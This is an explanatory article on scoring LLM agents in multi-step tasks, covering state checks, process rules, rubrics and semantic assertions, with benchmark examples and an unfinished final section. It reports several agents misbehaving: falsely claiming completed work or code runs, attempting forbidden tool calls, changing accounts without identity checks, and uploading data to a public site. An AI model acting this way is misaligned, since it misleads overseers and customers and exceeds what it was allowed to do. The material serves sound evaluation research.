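# Scoring LLM agents in multi-step workflows by process rules, environment checks, rubrics and semantic assertions

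## What is being evaluated, and the four kinds of check

A language-model agent is a large language model that calls software tools over many steps to complete a task, such as handling a refund, configuring a server or building a financial model. Evaluating whether it did the task properly is harder than marking an exam answer, because the agent changes records, writes files, talks to people and takes its steps in some order, and it can get one of these right and another wrong. Evaluators therefore combine several kinds of check. Four cover most of current practice: program checks of the state the agent leaves behind, rules about the order of its steps, rubrics for the files it produces, and judgments of what it said.

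An invented example illustrates the terms. A customer writes in to return a $40 lamp from order 1042, which also contains a $25 kettle. The agent must verify the customer's identity before opening the order. Before refunding anything, it must check that the lamp is eligible for return and get the customer's confirmation. It must send the refund to the original card. It must also write a one-page summary of the return and tell the customer that the refund takes 5 to 7 business days, without promising a date.

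### What happens in a run

The model only produces text. To look up the order, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as `get_order(order_id=1042)`. The software around the model, called the harness, executes the call against the shop's system, returns the result to the model and manages how much of the history the model receives. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

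A run is one attempt at the task, from a freshly reset shop to the end of the conversation. Evaluators repeat runs because the same agent may succeed on one and fail on the next. The trace, which many papers call a trajectory or transcript, is the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls, arguments and results. The environment state is what the databases, files and services contain at a given moment. An artifact is a file that the task asks for, here the return summary.

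An agent's trace can differ from the actual state of the environment. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a guest asking an AI travel agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent collects the booking reference, checks the reservation and reports that it has added the request. Anyone reading the conversation would think the job was done, but the agent never entered the request in the booking. A grader that sees only the final message might pass this run.

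### Sorting the requirements

To build a grader (the whole scoring apparatus of a task), you first split the task into requirements and decide what evidence would show whether each one has been met. The verifier in *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a system that generates simulated work environments, explicitly maps every requirement to a success condition, the observable evidence, a checker or rubric item, and a weight. The table below breaks the return example into its requirements. A "judge" in the table is a language model that decides whether a criterion holds.

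| Kind of check | Requirements in the return example | Evidence | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check | One $40 refund to the original card; the lamp marked returned; nothing else changed | The shop's records before and after the run | A program |
| Process constraint | Verify identity before opening the order; check eligibility before refunding; get confirmation before refunding | The trace | A program, if each step leaves a recognizable event |
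| Rubric | A one-page return summary, accurate and complete | The summary file | A judge or a person, with programs for the countable criteria |
| Semantic assertion | The agent says 5 to 7 business days and promises no date | The agent's messages in the trace | A judge |

A state check does not rely on the agent's own account of events. The scorers in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), for instance, read the final state of simulated bookings, orders and tickets, and work out the expected result from the original task data. State checks can also catch damage by requiring that nothing else changed, so that a refund for the kettle, or a second refund for the lamp, fails the run. But the final records hold little evidence of how they were produced. An agent that refunds the lamp and only then asks permission can leave exactly the same records as an agent that asked first.

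Process constraints are meant to catch that case, but they miss the opposite one, where a run respects all three orderings and still refunds the wrong item. They also depend on what the trace contains. A program can easily establish that the identity tool ran before the order tool. Confirmation is harder to check, because the trace shows that the customer sent a message before the refund, but a simple rule cannot reliably tell whether "I suppose so, what about the kettle?" counts as a yes. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for regulated customer service, avoids this problem by making confirmation a recorded event. In its default setup, the agent prepares a draft, and the surrounding software submits it only after the simulated customer confirms specified fields.

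Rubrics are used to score artifacts, where many different files would be acceptable. Some criteria need no judgment, such as whether the summary fits on one page and contains the order number, while others do, such as whether a colleague could follow it. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division across 300 tasks and 2,159 rubric items, though it uses "rubric" more broadly, to cover forbidden actions and tool parameters as well as text quality. A rubric applied only to the file can give a high score to one that is well written but false. For example, if the refund call failed and the agent never noticed, a tidy page recording a $40 refund could still receive full marks.

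The delivery-time statement needs a semantic assertion, which is a statement about the meaning of what the agent said, judged true or false of the run. A search for the string "5 to 7" would wrongly reject "five to seven working days" and accept "5 to 7 business days, so you'll have it by Friday", which makes the promise the shop wanted to avoid. Microsoft handles the equivalent requirement in the quiet-room task by asking a judge only whether the response says that the preference is subject to availability. Such a judge has no evidence about whether the agent did anything, so it would have passed the agent that left the booking untouched if that agent's false report had included the right disclaimer.

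The four kinds of check classify requirements, and they do not strictly determine whether a program or a judge does the checking. *EmailBench* (2026) uses a language model to assess ordering, which is a process requirement, from a shortened record of the tool calls, and acknowledges that the shortening limits how well the judge can verify individual actions. A rule applied to the full trace would work better where the steps are plain events. People can also check any of the four kinds of requirement. Anthropic considers human review the gold standard for quality but slow and expensive, and recommends using it to calibrate the judges.

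### From matching calls to hybrid graders

Early tests of tool use scored one call at a time. *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave models a request, such as transcribing a recording, and asked for the call that would load a suitable machine-learning model from a public collection. Several calls could be correct and unit tests could not easily tell them apart, so the researchers parsed the generated code into a syntax tree and looked for a matching call, with its essential arguments, in a database of known calls. A call could omit optional arguments and still match, but one that matched nothing in the database counted as a hallucination. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applied syntax-tree matching to serial and parallel calls in several programming languages and added stateful, multi-step settings.

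Scoring calls is not enough because an agent can make a valid call without completing the task correctly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on ThinkingBox, lists the ways this can happen: the agent may call the right function on the wrong record, update a record before collecting a required confirmation, or make a change the task did not require (a side effect).

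In 2024 several benchmarks moved to scoring the final state. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, and computed the reward for a run as

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where the first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the annotated goal state and the second is 1 if the agent's replies contain the required pieces of text. Either failure makes the product zero. The method works only if each task has a single correct outcome, so the researchers rewrote the customers' instructions, in places after more than 40 trial runs, until no ambiguity remained. They also stated the limitation themselves: an agent might issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, in breach of policy, and still earn full reward. AppWorld, a benchmark from the same year for agents that operate everyday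 apps through code, put more weight on damage. Its state-based tests, in Li and colleagues' description, accept alternative solutions while detecting collateral changes.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) added credit for partial completion. Its 175 tasks take place in a simulated software company, and each has checkpoints worth a set number of points. Short programs decide most checkpoints by inspecting the environment or the trace, while a language model grades unstructured deliverables against a rubric or a reference output. An agent that passes some checkpoints earns a partial score, but half of the available score is reserved for runs that pass them all. By the end of 2024, one benchmark therefore already had most of the parts of a layered grader, although it combined their results into a single total.

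*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines five separate criteria, and a task can use any subset of them: a database comparison, assertions about the final state, natural-language assertions about the conversation, a check for required information, and a check that the expected tool calls occurred. The benchmark's new telecom domain uses only the assertions about the final state.

Hybrid graders, which combine programs with judges, became common in 2026, but they vary widely in how much they rely on the judge. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, model-based judgments contribute 11.53% of the total score. In *EmailBench* they contribute half, and 43 of its scenarios have no program checks. *DuMateBench* (2026) bases 70% of its score on the judged quality of artifacts. *CFAgentBench* (2026), which covers construction finance, includes a judge in its released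 grader, but none of the paper's reported numbers use it. *AutomationBench* (2026) uses no judges and scores only the end state of each connected app, regardless of the route the agent took. Interpreting a hybrid benchmark's published score therefore requires knowing which checks produced it.

Yu and colleagues went furthest in keeping the parts separate. They report one verdict for the outcome and another for the process. They call a run a false pass if its outcome passes but its process fails, and 55.5% of their runs were false passes.

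### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents in this invented example each attempt the lamp return 100 times, and a run passes only if it meets every requirement. Agent A writes good summaries, but in 40 runs it refunds the card before the customer has confirmed. Agent B always waits for the confirmation, but in 40 runs its summary omits the amount or describes the wrong item.

| Runs passed, out of 100 | State | Process | Rubric | Semantic | Everything |
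|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Agent B | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

Both agents have a pass rate of 60%, but they should be treated differently. Agent A moves money without permission, which the shop might fix by making the refund tool refuse any call that lacks a recorded confirmation. Agent B causes a clerical annoyance that a template might fix. The pass rate also depends on which checks the evaluator wrote. With state checks alone, both agents score 100%. Adding only the process rules puts B ahead by 40 points, while adding only the rubric puts A ahead by the same margin. In tests of seven real models, Yu and colleagues found that including process compliance changed the ranking.

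The same ambiguity makes it harder to improve an agent. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe developers who run a standard benchmark, see the composite score shift by a few percentage points and cannot tell why.

### Layer and stage

Splitting the score by kind of check, or layer, shows a developer what sort of requirement failed. To find where in the workflow it failed, the developer also needs to know the stage, which is one of the successive parts of the work. The stages in the return example are lookup, eligibility, confirmation, refund, summary and closing message.

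Failures in the same layer can occur at different stages of the workflow. Opening the order before verifying identity and refunding before confirmation both break process constraints, but the first happens at lookup and the second at the refund. Failures at one stage can also belong to different layers. At the refund stage, an agent that refunds $65 instead of the correct $40 fails a state check, while an agent that refunds $40 before confirmation fails a process constraint.

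The distinction matters most when one mistake spreads. Suppose the agent wrongly picks the kettle at lookup, and the customer confirms without reading closely. The agent then refunds $25, marks the kettle as returned and writes a summary about a kettle. The state check and the rubric both fail because of the single mistake at lookup. A developer who looked only at which layers failed might start rewriting the instructions for summaries. For this reason, hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, a practitioner's guide, advises recording the first upstream failure. It also advises checking the tool name, the arguments, the result and the resulting state separately.

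*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit of 150 failed runs, adds a step before either label, in which the evaluator asks whether the fault lay with the agent, the task, the recorded evidence or the grader. In 16 of the 150 failures, the grader had rejected legitimate work. The audit assigns a stage and a reason only to failures caused by the agent. Of these, 39.3% were failures of verification and feedback, 35.2% were failures of planning, and 13.9% were failures of execution and grounding (carrying out an action or finding the right thing on the screen to act on). These distinctions could not be recovered from the benchmarks' single scores.

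## Deciding whether the path counts or only the result

A grader that requires the agent to take a particular route can reject legitimate work. Before writing any checks, a designer therefore has to decide whether a run can fail because of how the agent worked, even if the records it left are correct. Practitioners disagree about this, and the choice can change scores substantially. On CXBench, the customer-service benchmark by Yu and colleagues, agents passed 69% of runs when only the result counted and 14% when the process counted too.

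### The case for scoring only the result

Microsoft's engineers advise developers to "test outcomes, not trajectories". Their example of a bad test, from the quiet-room task, compares the agent's tool calls with a fixed list: fetch the booking, fetch the customer's profile, modify the booking, update the ticket. A sensible agent might open the support ticket first, skip an unneeded profile, or repeat a lookup after a temporary error. The test would fail all of these agents for departing from the one solution its author had in mind, even though each could have added the request to the booking.

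Their replacement test checks the booking and the ticket after the run. It passes if the quiet-room request is on the booking and the ticket is solved with the right resolution, whatever steps the agent took. This is appealing because those records affect the hotel and the guest, and the guest doesn't care about the order of the lookups. Such a test also keeps working when a newer model finds a shorter route.

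Mullen and Gunderman give similar advice for coding agents. On complex tasks a model may take an unexpected but correct path, so they warn against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools. They recommend a looser check, such as a judge that considers whether the agent's chosen steps solved the problem safely. Such a judge still has to examine the path, because it cannot assess the safety of steps it ignores.

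Microsoft also makes an exception for tasks that require or prohibit a specific action. Tool calls matter in those tasks, and otherwise they serve as supporting evidence. The ThinkingBox tasks that Li and colleagues describe specify policy constraints and forbidden collateral changes as well as expected changes. So the disagreement is mostly about whether the path should count by default. Microsoft's objection is very strong against a test that matches the whole list of calls, but much weaker against a rule that one event must come before another, since such a rule doesn't constrain the rest of the run.

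Result checks can also be brittle. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-Bench after finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic calls this a better solution for the user, though the airline might disagree. Either way, the benchmark's designers had to decide in advance which final states were acceptable, and they didn't account for the one the model reached.

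### What the final state leaves out

The argument for scoring the path starts with obligations that leave no mark on the records. Yu and colleagues take an example from Regulation E, the US rule on electronic fund transfers. A bank may require a customer who reports an error orally to confirm it in writing, but it must say so at the time and give the address to write to. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only one of them gave the customer this information. A customer who isn't told may well never send the confirmation, and the filed dispute wouldn't show why.

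Reading also usually changes nothing. When the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea jointly tested three agents (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026), the agents often completed the task but also opened information they did not need or disclosed it to the wrong people. The institutes concluded that evaluators should score capability and data handling separately.

A check of the final state can miss a forbidden action that the backend refused. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 business tasks, scoring each task by a list of checks that must all pass. In one task, the user asks to move an appointment that belongs to another customer and claims to have authorization. Thirteen systems called the tool that releases the existing slot, ten at the first request and three after follow-ups. The other three, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude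 Haiku 4.5, never called it. The backend refused all 19 calls with a permission error, so the appointment didn't move and a check of the final state would have found nothing wrong. The judge that read the agents' replies also passed twelve of the thirteen. Only the log of attempted calls showed that all thirteen had tried to release the slot.

The best reason to count the blocked call as a failure, even though the permission system worked, is that the evaluation is about the agent. The same agent may later use a tool without such a restriction, and its behavior here is evidence of what it would do there. But a permission error is not misconduct in itself, since an agent sometimes finds out what it may do by trying. Banerjee and colleagues allow for this by checking only for calls that the task explicitly forbids. In a control experiment, a permitted lookup that ended in the same error passed.

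It is harder to say how much path checks add in general. Banerjee and colleagues analyzed 3,330 runs by six agents, of which 592 failed. In 257 of the failures, exactly one kind of check failed: a check on the calls (a missing call, a wrong argument, a wrong order or a forbidden attempt) in 146, the judgment of the reply in 110, and the check of the final state in one. Part of the gap between call checks and state checks comes from the benchmark's design, because 529 of the 555 tasks name required calls, while only 200 check any state. Some of the failures might also have shown up in the final state if more tasks had checked it.

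Other cases are open to Microsoft's objection. In one run, the task's checks required the agent to query a tool for incompatible products, but the agent queried it for compatible ones. The judge accepted the reply. The failed check does not show whether the customer was worse off, because that depends on what the query returned.

Path checks cannot replace state checks either. In another of the benchmark's tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed a $15.50 payment, sent the receipt, awarded loyalty points and logged the transaction. When the user kept asking for details, it ran the whole sequence again. The run contained every required call in the right order and the judge accepted the reply, but the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155.

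Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, argue for scoring the steps that research agents take as well as their final answers. For each task, they wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the steps and had a language model fill it in from the full trace. One task was to find the total points that drivers over 28 scored at a particular Formula 1 race. GPT-4.1 got the right total but added the numbers up itself instead of using the code tool, so its compliance score fell to 84 out of 100. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 for compliance but gave a wrong answer. The o3-mini model scored 25 because it never looked up the race calendar, made up the next race and falsely reported running code. The study covers only 20 tasks, but it shows that an agent can reach the right answer despite skipping a required step, or a wrong one while following the process closely.

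### CXBench's count of false passes

Yu and colleagues used CXBench to try to measure how often a correct result comes with a broken process. The benchmark has 120 tasks, 20 each in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer and uses the tools of a simulated institution.

The process requirements come from 53 rule cards, which Yu and colleagues made by extracting 55 obligations from regulatory texts and merging duplicates. Each card cites the regulation and states when the obligation applies, what the agent must do, what evidence in the trace would show it, and which check decides whether the agent complied. The Regulation E card applies when the customer reports the error orally and the bank requires written confirmation. The evidence is a message stating the requirement and the address, and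 the check is that this message comes before the agent asks the customer to confirm the draft dispute. The researchers chose that deadline, which is not in the regulation, because the trace shows it clearly.

A program decides whether the final records are right. The process verdict combines a set of programmed rules, covering matters such as order and permissions, with a judge that works through a checklist for the task:

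$$r_{\text{process}} = r_{\text{rule}} \wedge r_{\text{judge}}, \qquad r_{\text{false pass}} = r_{\text{outcome}} \wedge \neg\, r_{\text{process}}$$

Each $r$ is true or false, $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". A run passes on process only if it satisfies both the rules and the judge.

Seven models each attempted every task once, for a total of 840 runs. The outcome was right in 582 runs (69.3%), and 116 of those (13.8% of all runs) also passed on process. The remaining 466 runs with the right outcome failed on process. These were false passes, and they made up 80.1% of the runs that a result-only grader would have accepted. The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3% of runs passed on outcome and 5.7% passed on both.

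| Model (120 runs each) | Outcome passes | Both pass | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| glm-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% | 55.8% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 77.5% | 13.3% | 64.2% |
| qwen3.6-plus | 70.8% | 15.0% | 55.8% |
| qwen3.5-plus | 70.8% | 8.3% | 62.5% |
| gpt-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% | 43.3% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 62.5% | 2.5% | 60.0% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 15.0% | 46.7% |

Counting process as well as outcome changes the order of the models. gpt-5.4 moves from fifth to second, and the smaller gpt-5.4-mini moves from last to a tie for third. These positions are rough because each model had 120 runs, and only six of the 21 pairwise differences in the both-pass rate are statistically significant. Still, the process scores give someone choosing a model for a bank a reason to prefer glm-5.1 to deepseek-v4-flash, which the outcome scores do not.

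One of the insurance runs illustrates a false pass. The agent, gpt-5.4-mini, read the policy, prepared a request for a total-loss review, gave the customer the required notices and corrected the draft. The customer confirmed the new version, and CXBench's software submitted it. The submitted request was correct, but the run failed the rules because the agent never checked whether the person reporting had the authority to do so. The judge also flagged that the agent had not carried the notices over to the corrected draft. An insurer would probably worry about the missing authority check, but the complaint about the notices is more debatable because the customer had already received them.

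### How much the number depends on the rules

The 80% false-pass rate depends on the grader as well as the agents. Of the 466 false passes, the judge alone caught 329, the programmed rules alone caught 38, and both caught 99. If Yu and colleagues had used only the programmed rules, 445 of the 840 runs (53%) would have passed on both result and process, instead of 13.8%. The result therefore depends mostly on how a language model applied a checklist, although an expert who reviewed 120 of the traces agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 failing verdicts. The judge labels each failed item as critical, major or minor, but the labels don't affect the score, so a single minor failure fails the run.

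Yu and colleagues also showed how much one group of rules can change the score. By default, the software around the agent handles submission in CXBench, but in a second mode the agent has the submission tools itself. Under the original rules, gpt-5.4 passed both outcome and process in 20.83% of runs in the default mode and in 0.83% (one run out of 120) when it could submit directly. The original rules forbid the agent to submit, so in the second mode it failed for using a tool it had been given, and the drop is not evidence that it became reckless. When the researchers rescored the direct-submit traces without the submission-specific checks, the both-pass rate rose to 18.33%. The remaining difference from the default mode is well within chance.

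That rescoring is somewhat generous. Removing only the ban on submitting raises the number of passing runs from 1 to 9. Reaching 22 also requires dropping the checks that the customer had confirmed the draft and that the submission matched it, along with the judge's versions of the same points. A bank would care about some of those checks. Even with the lenient scoring, 59 of the 81 runs with the right outcome failed on process. The gap between outcome and process therefore remains under both sets of rules, but its size can't be assumed to hold on another benchmark. Researchers using a different framework, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, found that 27% to 78% of reported successes contained hidden violations.

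Deleting the programmed rules one at a time has less effect, because the judge's verdicts stay in place and the judge rejected 428 of the 466 false passes. The biggest change comes from deleting an insurance rule that requires the agent to read the policy summary before checking the reporter's authority. Without it, qwen3.6-plus passes 24 tasks instead of 18. Yu and colleagues say that this order comes from an institution's workflow and that the regulations they cite do not prescribe it. The rule also fails runs that skip one of the two steps, which may be serious, but doing both in the reverse order seems unlikely to harm anyone.

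### Which violations matter

The same doubt applies more strongly to AgentPex, a tool that Sharma, Barke and Zorn built to find violations automatically (*Willful Disobedience*, 2026). A language model turns the agent's instructions and tool descriptions into explicit rules, and judges then compare each trace with those rules. The researchers applied AgentPex to 424 τ²-Bench runs by three models from 2024 and 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the benchmark's full reward in 58 of its runs, and 48 of those (83%) contained at least one violation.

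One of these runs concerns a customer with seven flight reservations who suspects that some are duplicates. The agent found the overlaps, asked which flights to cancel, and canceled the two that the customer named. AgentPex marked it down for writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, for not looking the reservations up again afterwards, and for remarking that the itinerary now made more sense. All three depart from the agent's instructions or from the plan that AgentPex derived for the task, but the customer probably would not have minded any of them.

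AgentPex recorded 723 violations across all 140 of Claude's runs, successful or not. In 449 of these violations, the agent combined text for the user with a tool call in one message. Most airlines would not mind this unless the text announced a success before the tool had returned. In another 11, the agent did a sum itself instead of calling the calculator, for instance correctly adding $248 and $259 to get $507. In 30, it did not check the records after changing them. This omission deserves more attention than the other violations because a tool can fail silently, but in a run with full reward the state check has already confirmed that the change went through. These counts don't show how many of the 48 flawed successes would remain if an evaluator dropped the rule about messages, but the number could be much smaller.

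In seven instances, o4-mini changed a customer's account without verifying the customer's identity. It was the only one of the three models to do this. Yet it scored 80.6 out of 100 for following the workflow rules, against 59.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a reader who compared only those scores would pick the model that skipped authentication.

The violations seem mostly genuine, since human annotators checked 13 that AgentPex had flagged and found no false alarms. The difficulty is deciding which ones matter. Sharma and colleagues ask how a designer should separate instructions that an agent must obey from advice, and they expect developers to stop paying attention to a tool that reports every lapse of style alongside every security failure. Gritta and colleagues propose weighting each step by its risk in the application. However, they counted mental arithmetic as a high-risk omission on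 their Formula 1 task, so weights help only if somebody has first considered what harm skipping a step could cause.

### Choosing for each requirement

Neither side's default works for a whole task, so it is better for a designer to ask three questions about each requirement.

If the final records show whether the agent met a requirement, a check of the final state is enough and leaves the agent free to choose its route. Designers can overlook this. In one CRM-Agent-Bench run, GPT-5.5 took two payments and never called the tool that logs them. This looks like a missing step, and the benchmark's check on required calls caught it, but a state check would also have caught it because the audit log was empty at the end of the run.

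A requirement should be able to fail a run only if the designer can name a harm that skipping it would cause to a customer, the business or a third party. Breaking a legal duty counts as harm even if nobody complains. Requirements that don't meet this test may still be worth counting. The test keeps an agent from failing for breaking a rule whose only basis is that the reference solution happened to follow it.

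Each requirement is best scored with the cheapest check that can decide it. Anthropic describes code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form, and model-based graders as flexible but more expensive and less consistent. AgentPex needs about nine model calls, 139 seconds and two cents per trace, whereas a program that compares the positions of two events in a log costs almost nothing and gives the same answer every time.

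The table below applies these questions to the lamp return. Its last row is a step that a designer might copy from a reference solution.

| Requirement | Do the records show it? | Who is harmed if the agent skips it? | Cheapest sufficient check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $40 refund to the original card, lamp marked returned, nothing else changed | Yes | The customer or the shop | Program on the records |
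| Identity verified before the order is opened | No | A customer whose order a stranger reads | Program on the trace |
| Eligibility checked before the refund | Only when the item is ineligible | The shop | Program on the trace, plus a second task |
| Confirmation before the refund | Not unless the shop stores it with a time | A customer who had not agreed | Program if confirmation is a recorded event, otherwise a judge |
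| One-page summary, accurate and complete | Yes, in the file | Staff who rely on it | Program for length and order number, judge for the rest |
| 5 to 7 business days, no promised date | No | A customer who counts on a date | Judge on the messages |
| Order looked up again after the refund | No | Nobody, if the refund is correct | None |

Eligibility is the least obvious row. The lamp in this task is eligible, so an agent that skips the check still leaves the correct records. A rule on the trace will catch the omission, but it may also fail an agent that worked out eligibility from the purchase date without calling the eligibility tool. A second version of the task, in which the lamp is past its return date, tests whether the agent considers eligibility at all. An agent that doesn't will refund the lamp, and the state check will catch it. Anthropic also recommends such pairs, because developers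 who test only the cases where an agent should act end up with an agent that acts too often.

To enforce the identity requirement, the shop could build its order tool so that an order can't be opened until the agent has verified the customer. No stranger's order would then be exposed, and the ordering rule would never flag an opened order. The designer still has to decide whether an agent fails if it tries to open the order before verifying the customer. If the shop plans to give the same agent other tools without this safeguard, it should count the attempt as a failure.

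## Building the test environment and checking what the agent changed in it

To check that an agent refunded the lamp and changed nothing else, an evaluator needs a shop with known starting records, tools that really change those records, a customer who answers questions, and a way to restore everything before the next run. ThinkingBox, Microsoft's system for testing agents on business tasks, has an unusually explicit specification of all this. Li and colleagues define each task as

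$$x = (b_0, g, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{U}, \mathcal{C})$$

The table shows what the five parts would be in the return example.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the return example |
|---|---|---|
| $b_0$ | The backend's records at the start | Order 1042 with a delivered lamp and kettle, the purchase date, the original card, no refunds |
| $g$ | What the user wants and knows | Return the lamp; name, email address, order number |
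| $\mathcal{T}$ | The tools the agent can call | Verify identity, open order, check eligibility, issue refund, mark item returned, add note, write file |
| $\mathcal{U}$ | How the simulated user replies | Gives a fact only when asked; agrees to a $40 refund for the lamp |
| $\mathcal{C}$ | The hidden checks | One $40 refund to the original card, lamp marked returned, no harmful changes, and so on |

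The agent also receives the company's policy, which tells it when a return is allowed and what it must do first.

### Starting records and tools

The starting records should make mistakes possible. Order 1042 includes a kettle as well as the lamp because, with only the lamp, an agent that barely read the request would still refund the right item. Li and colleagues include related records for a similar reason. A customer may already have a failed payment or a support ticket, and if there is a ticket, an agent that always opens a new one will create a duplicate. Before the agent starts, their reviewers also check that every identifier in the records resolves and that the systems agree, since the agent could otherwise fail because of a contradiction the designer introduced.

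The designer also has to fix the date in the test environment, which is easy to forget. The lamp may be eligible for return today but not next month. Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) ran into a date problem in *MultiVerse*, a benchmark of errands across 35 simulated services such as email, calendars and payments. One of their harnesses inserted the real date into the model's instructions, although the task had its own simulated date. GPT-6 Astra followed the real date and acted on the wrong days. The researchers changed the harness to supply the task's date.

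The tools also have to let the agent make mistakes. If the refund tool accepted only the exact price of an eligible item, a check on the amount would test the tool and not the agent. That may be the right design for a real shop, but the evaluator should know whether a passing check reflects the tool or the agent. Offering only the tools a task needs also makes the task easier. In MultiVerse, part of the work is finding the right service, since agents can choose from a median of 148.5 tools per task and the reference solutions use a median of nine.

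When a tool call fails, ThinkingBox passes the error to the agent instead of silently repairing it. An agent that tries to refund a card the shop no longer accepts should see the rejection and deal with it. But the agent can do nothing about an outage at the company hosting the model. Yang and colleagues leave runs with such outages unscored and repeat them. Li and colleagues count them as failures, which is simpler but can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its work.

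### A customer who waits to be asked

Customers rarely supply everything in their first message, so Li and colleagues split the user's side of the task into an opening request, which the software sends word for word, and facts that the simulated user may reveal later. In the return example, the customer might open with "I'd like to return the lamp I bought" and give the order number and email address only when the agent asks.

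The opening request should also leave out the customer's confirmation. If the customer began with "yes, please refund $40 to my card", the agent would have nothing left to confirm, so a rule requiring confirmation before the refund would test very little.

After the opening message, a language model writes the customer's replies. In ThinkingBox, it receives the visible conversation and the permitted facts, but no tool calls or backend records. It is instructed to answer only what the agent asked, to copy names, numbers and dates exactly, and to reply "I don't know" if it has no answer. It cannot act on the shop's systems or see the hidden checks, so it cannot leak them. Each conversation can have at most ten of these replies.

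Withholding facts shows whether the agent notices that something is missing. In one MultiVerse task, the user asks the agent to record a bakery customer's extra order of bread rolls and croissants, without giving the quantities. In one attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for them and entered six rolls and 24 croissants. In another, under a different harness, it entered one of each without asking. Across the benchmark's multi-turn tasks, 29.5% of attempts ended without any reply from the user, almost always because the agent had asked nothing. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of those in which the user replied. When an agent succeeded without asking, it was usually because a default happened to match the answer or the records contained a hint. A designer should therefore withhold facts that are hard to guess, such as an order number, rather than a choice between two items,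 such as a lamp and a kettle, which an agent has an even chance of guessing.

The simulated customer can also make mistakes that cause an agent to fail. If the customer invents an order number, even a careful agent may open the wrong order. Li and colleagues had two language models review 19,390 customer replies for unsupported or contradictory claims that mattered to the task, and the models flagged 6.33% of the replies. Two people then checked a sample of 60 flagged replies and 60 that the models had cleared. They confirmed only about half of the flagged replies but agreed with the models on all the cleared ones, so the true error rate is probably lower than 6%.

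The differences between agents are more worrying. The models flagged 23.88% of customer replies in conversations with GPT-5.2, but only 0.39% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B, although the customer was the same model with the same instructions. Perhaps some agents ask for details that the customer doesn't have, and it makes them up. Nobody checked these separate rates by hand. If they are even roughly right, a simulator that looks reliable on average may still disadvantage particular agents.

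Giving the simulated user a narrower role seems to reduce its errors. Yang and colleagues limit theirs to clarification, and human reviewers found no violation of its guidelines in 97 of 100 conversations. They contrast this with τ²-Bench, which reports errors in 40% to 47% of conversations with the simulator it inherited from τ-bench and in 16% of conversations in its own telecom domain. The studies counted errors differently, so the percentages are not directly comparable. A narrow role also makes the tests less realistic. Neither ThinkingBox nor MultiVerse tests an agent against a customer who misremembers the order or changes their mind halfway through.

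### The hidden checks and the verdict

When the run ends, ThinkingBox extracts the changes that the agent made and applies the task's checks:

$$e = \Delta_x(s_0, s_T, \rho)$$

$$V = c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_m$$

Here $s_0$ is the state at the start, $s_T$ is the state at the last step, $T$, and $\rho$ is the trace of the run. For task $x$, the program $\Delta_x$ compares the two states, using the trace, and returns the lasting changes $e$. Li and colleagues call all of these changes "side effects", including the ones the task asked for. Each of the $m$ checks, $c_i$, can use the final state, the changes and the agent's response, and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The verdict $V$ is the product of these results, so one failed check fails the whole run, as in τ-bench.

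The formula can include both backend and response checks. All 507 tasks check the backend, but only 30 also check the response. In the other 477, an agent can make the right change, tell the customer something false about it, and still pass. Li and colleagues accept this because judging every response would add the judge's inconsistency to the main score. This is a large omission for a customer-facing agent, and a shop building its own evaluation would probably want more response checks.

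### Isolation and reset

Suppose an agent completes the lamp return and the evaluator starts a second run without restoring the records. The lamp is already marked returned and the card already has the $40 refund. An agent that correctly declines to refund it again will fail a check that expects a new refund. ThinkingBox prevents this by starting each run from the same $b_0$ in a separate session. Runs may not share database rows, stored tool results or changes, even when they are simultaneous. Without this separation, repeated runs would not be independent attempts, so their success rate would mean little.

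The agent also must not have access to the answers. Claw-Eval, a 300-task suite by Ye and colleagues, divides each run into setup, execution and judging. Setup creates a fresh container (a sealed-off software environment) holding only what the agent needs for the task. The grading material stays inaccessible until the agent has stopped.

Access to the wider internet creates a similar problem. Yang and colleagues removed or confined the web, terminal and file access that their harnesses normally provide, partly because an agent could otherwise find published copies of the reference solutions. Before they finished restricting access, one agent uploaded an image to a public file-sharing site to complete a task, and the graders passed it. Because of the restrictions, the scores do not measure everything these harnesses can do. An agent that could write a short script, for example, might do better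 in real use than in the benchmark.

### What to record

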